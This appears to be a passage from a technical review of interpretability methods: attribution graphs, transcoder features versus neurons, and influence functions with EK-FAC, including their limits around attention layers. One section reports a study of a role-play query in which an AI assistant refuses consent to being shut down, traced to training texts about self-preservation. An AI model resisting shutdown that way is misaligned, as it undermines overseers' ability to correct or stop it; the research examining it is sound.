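Kamath and colleagues call the new method a significant qualitative improvement and support this with case studies. These show that the missing information was decisive on particular prompts, but not how much more of a model's behaviour the extended graphs explain on average. To measure that, researchers could take a random sample of prompts, change features that are important in the old and new graphs, and compare how well each graph predicts the result.

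The method also explains attention scores rather than the attention weights computed from them. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores of other words. The calculations include these negative contributions, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand.

Other researchers have approached the same problem without transcoders. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) use a single run of the model to identify the low-dimensional signals that cause an attention head to attend from one token to another. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components, and find that high attention scores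 arise when a query and a key align within these components.

### When the gap matters less

Graphs with frozen attention are still used, and they suit some problems well. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses them to test whether a model plans a word before writing it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows it, "accountant". In the graphs for Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" are already active at "is", and they activate other features that promote "an".

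Hanna and Ameisen note that the edge strengths are exact only if the attention patterns are taken as given. This matters little here, because the planned word and the choice of article are at the same position, so no information has to move between positions. They also confirmed the result by changing the features in the model itself. Setting the planning features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a". The graphs are less informative about how "financial records" led to "accountant", because that step depends on which words the attention heads attended to.

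Attribution graphs can also explain an internal state instead of an output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace the score of a linear probe, such as one that detects toxic language, and compare the features that contribute to it with those that contribute to the next-token prediction. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any predicted token. Removing features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed every prediction but lowered the probe score only to 101.8.

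This resembles the separation between recognizing harm and refusing, although Palit and colleagues studied toxicity, not refusal. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe hardly changed its score. All the features in both graphs come from transcoders for MLP layers, so the experiment shows that different MLP features support detection and output, but it can't show whether the two also depend on different attention heads.

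### Are transcoder features better than neurons?

Researchers trained transcoders because they considered neurons too hard to interpret. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question whether training them is necessary. They studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features closely copy a single neuron. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron's input and output directions.

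Their definition has to deal with gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation depends on two dot products, g and u. When g is large, the activation is close to their product, and

g × u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

A neuron's activation is large and positive only when the input matches the sum of the neuron's two input rows, and large and negative only when the input matches their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

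In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features produced between 58% and 83% of all feature activations, depending on the model's size. They were much rarer in early layers. The researchers also compared transcoders directly with the MLP layer's own neurons, after setting all but the most active ones to zero:

| Test | Better result |
|---|---|
| Reproducing the MLP layer's output | Transcoder features |
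| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons, after training a linear correction |
| Detecting concepts with a few units | Neurons equal or better for all eight transcoders tested |
| Having a unit that responds to a specific two-word phrase | Transcoder features (75.6% of phrases, compared with almost none) |

The qualification in the second row is necessary because, without the correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions less well than transcoders did, as Ameisen and colleagues had reported.

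Shabalin and Piotrowski also write that only neuron features recur when the same transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Their counts support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. Neuron features made up 78% of the recurring features in transcoders with 32,000 features, but only 48% in those with a million. Large transcoders therefore seem to learn some stable structure that single neurons don't capture.

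These results could reduce the compute needed to build attribution graphs, since a model's neurons are available without further training. The graphs would be no more complete, because neurons and trained features both divide up the MLP layers, and neither shows why an attention head attended to one token and not another.

### How influence functions trace an answer to training data

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a training example had more weight. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, where θ stands for all the model's weights, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z. If z gets an extra weight ε, training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and at the new minimum

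∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. To find the effect on some output f(θ), such as the log-probability of an answer, we multiply by the gradient of f:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Adding one more copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N.

Suppose a model with a single weight θ is trained to predict ten numbers whose average is 5, with the loss ½(θ − z)². Training gives θ = 5, and the Hessian H is 1. For a new example of 16, the gradient is 5 − 16 = −11, so the influence on θ is 11 and the estimated change, which requires no retraining, is 11/10 = 1.1. Retraining on all eleven numbers gives θ = 66/11 = 6, an actual change of 1, which is close to the estimate.

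Language models are harder because training stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and because H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replace H with G + λI. G approximates H but never has negative curvature, and the constant λ keeps the inverse stable. The result estimates how the model would respond if it had to stay close to its trained state, which they acknowledge may differ from the effect of full retraining.

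### What EK-FAC approximates, and why it covered only MLP weights

G is still far too large to invert, or even to store. Grosse and colleagues approximate it with a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which has three main steps:

1. Treat each weight matrix as independent of all the others, so that G splits into one block per matrix.
2. Approximate each block with two much smaller matrices, A and S. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of the matrix's input and the gradient at its output. A records how the inputs vary together, and S does the same for the output gradients.
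3. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, then measure how much the real gradients vary along each combination of them. These measurements replace the less accurate values that A and S alone would imply.

One MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 × 6,400 weights, so its full block of G would have about 100 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores only about 54 million numbers. In tests, it was about as accurate as an older iterative method and much faster.

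Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to MLP weights and treated all others as fixed. They did this "for simplicity", and because MLP layers hold most of the weights and the ROME paper had located factual knowledge there. They added that they were probably missing some patterns of influence. The mathematics also works for attention layers, because their query, key, value and output matrices multiply an input vector by a weight matrix too.

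Because EK-FAC treats the weight matrices as independent, its influence estimate is a sum with one term per matrix. Leaving out attention removes terms from the sum, which can change the ranking of training examples. Suppose document A has an influence of 0.05 through MLP weights and 0.01 through attention weights, while document B has 0.03 and 0.06. An MLP-only ranking puts A first, although B has the larger total influence.

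Unlike an attribution graph, an influence function doesn't freeze the attention patterns. If a training example would change an early MLP layer in a way that changes where later heads attend, the gradients include that effect. But when the influence function covers only MLP layers, it leaves out how the example would change the attention weights.

### Which layers carry the influence?

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In the largest, influence was spread roughly evenly over the MLP layers on average, but it varied with the type of query. It was concentrated in the upper layers for memorized quotations and simple factual completions, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. For role-play queries, such as one in which an AI assistant refuses consent to being shut down, influence was also mostly in the middle layers,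 with some in the lower and upper ones.

Researchers ranked training texts using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For an answer about a superintelligent AI, the highest-ranked text from the upper layers was about businesses but shared the phrase "survive and thrive" with the answer. The highest-ranked text from the middle layers discussed why a machine with a goal would want to preserve its own existence. Middle layers therefore seem to connect texts by theme, and lower and upper layers by wording.

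Grosse and colleagues see this as consistent with the ROME paper's claim that knowledge is in the middle layers. But simple factual completions, the queries most like those in the ROME paper, had their influence concentrated in the upper layers. This doesn't contradict the ROME paper, since the two methods measure different things, but for the same reason the results offer little support for its claim. The results also can't support the claim that knowledge is in MLP layers rather than attention, since Grosse and colleagues assumed this when they chose which weights to measure.

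The role-play results have a similar limit. For the shutdown query, the most influential text in the largest model was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal wants its human crew to stay. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that role-play comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. These texts are good evidence for imitation, but "middle layers" here means middle MLP layers. The examples that shaped the attention weights could be different, or could act at different depths. This matters because steering experiments found that particular attention heads strongly affect a model's persona.

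### Does reasoning depend less on individual documents?

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to compare reasoning with factual recall. It ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

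For the 7B model, the top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that influenced one mathematical answer also tended to influence others that required the same procedure. For questions about the slope of a line, the top documents often explained how to calculate it, in equations or code. Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying general procedures instead of retrieving answers.

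Ruis and colleagues state the same limitation as Grosse and colleagues, but it matters more in their study because they compare factual and reasoning tasks. If documents had the same total influence on both, but 80% of it passed through MLP weights for facts and only 40% for reasoning, an MLP-only measurement would make documents look twice as influential for facts. They suggest that future work examine how the low influence for reasoning relates to attention, since earlier research found that attention heads perform some kinds of reasoning.

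This problem affects their other findings less. If similar documents influence similar mathematical questions through the MLP weights, that pattern is real whatever happens in attention. They also tested the scores by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and training the model again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents, so MLP-only influence scores can identify documents that matter, even if they miss others.

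### Has anyone compared rankings with and without attention?

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) conclude that middle attention layers are better than other layers for estimating the influence of training examples, which may look like such a comparison. They trained four models on language tasks with a fifth of the labels wrong, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores, and retrained. With the best scores, this should remove the most mislabelled examples and give the most accurate model.

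The researchers calculated separate scores from the word embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the final classification layer. In Mistral-7B, early and middle attention layers worked best on most tasks, and the best choice of layers beat the worst by 10% to 15%. In Llama-3.2-1B, no choice did better than removing examples at random. But the researchers placed LoRA adapters only on the query and value matrices and never calculated scores from MLP weights, whereas Grosse and colleagues left out attention layers. The results show that attention layers can be more useful than embeddings or the classification layer, but not whether they are more useful than MLP layers.

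None of these three studies ranks the same training examples both with and without attention weights. Technical limits are no longer the main obstacle to this comparison. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that collects gradients from whichever layers the user selects, supports EK-FAC and works on models with up to 110 billion parameters. Its basic formula applies to any linear layer, so it can cover attention matrices as well as MLP matrices.

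A direct comparison would use the same questions and rank the same documents three times, using MLP weights, attention weights and both together. If the top documents were nearly the same in all three rankings, examining only MLP layers would be a harmless way to save computation. If they differed, researchers could remove each set of top documents, retrain the model and see which removal changed its answers most. They would also need to account for the larger number of MLP weights. EK-FAC treats all weight matrices as independent, so even the combined ranking would ignore how changes to attention and MLP weights affect each other during training, but the retraining test would include those effects.
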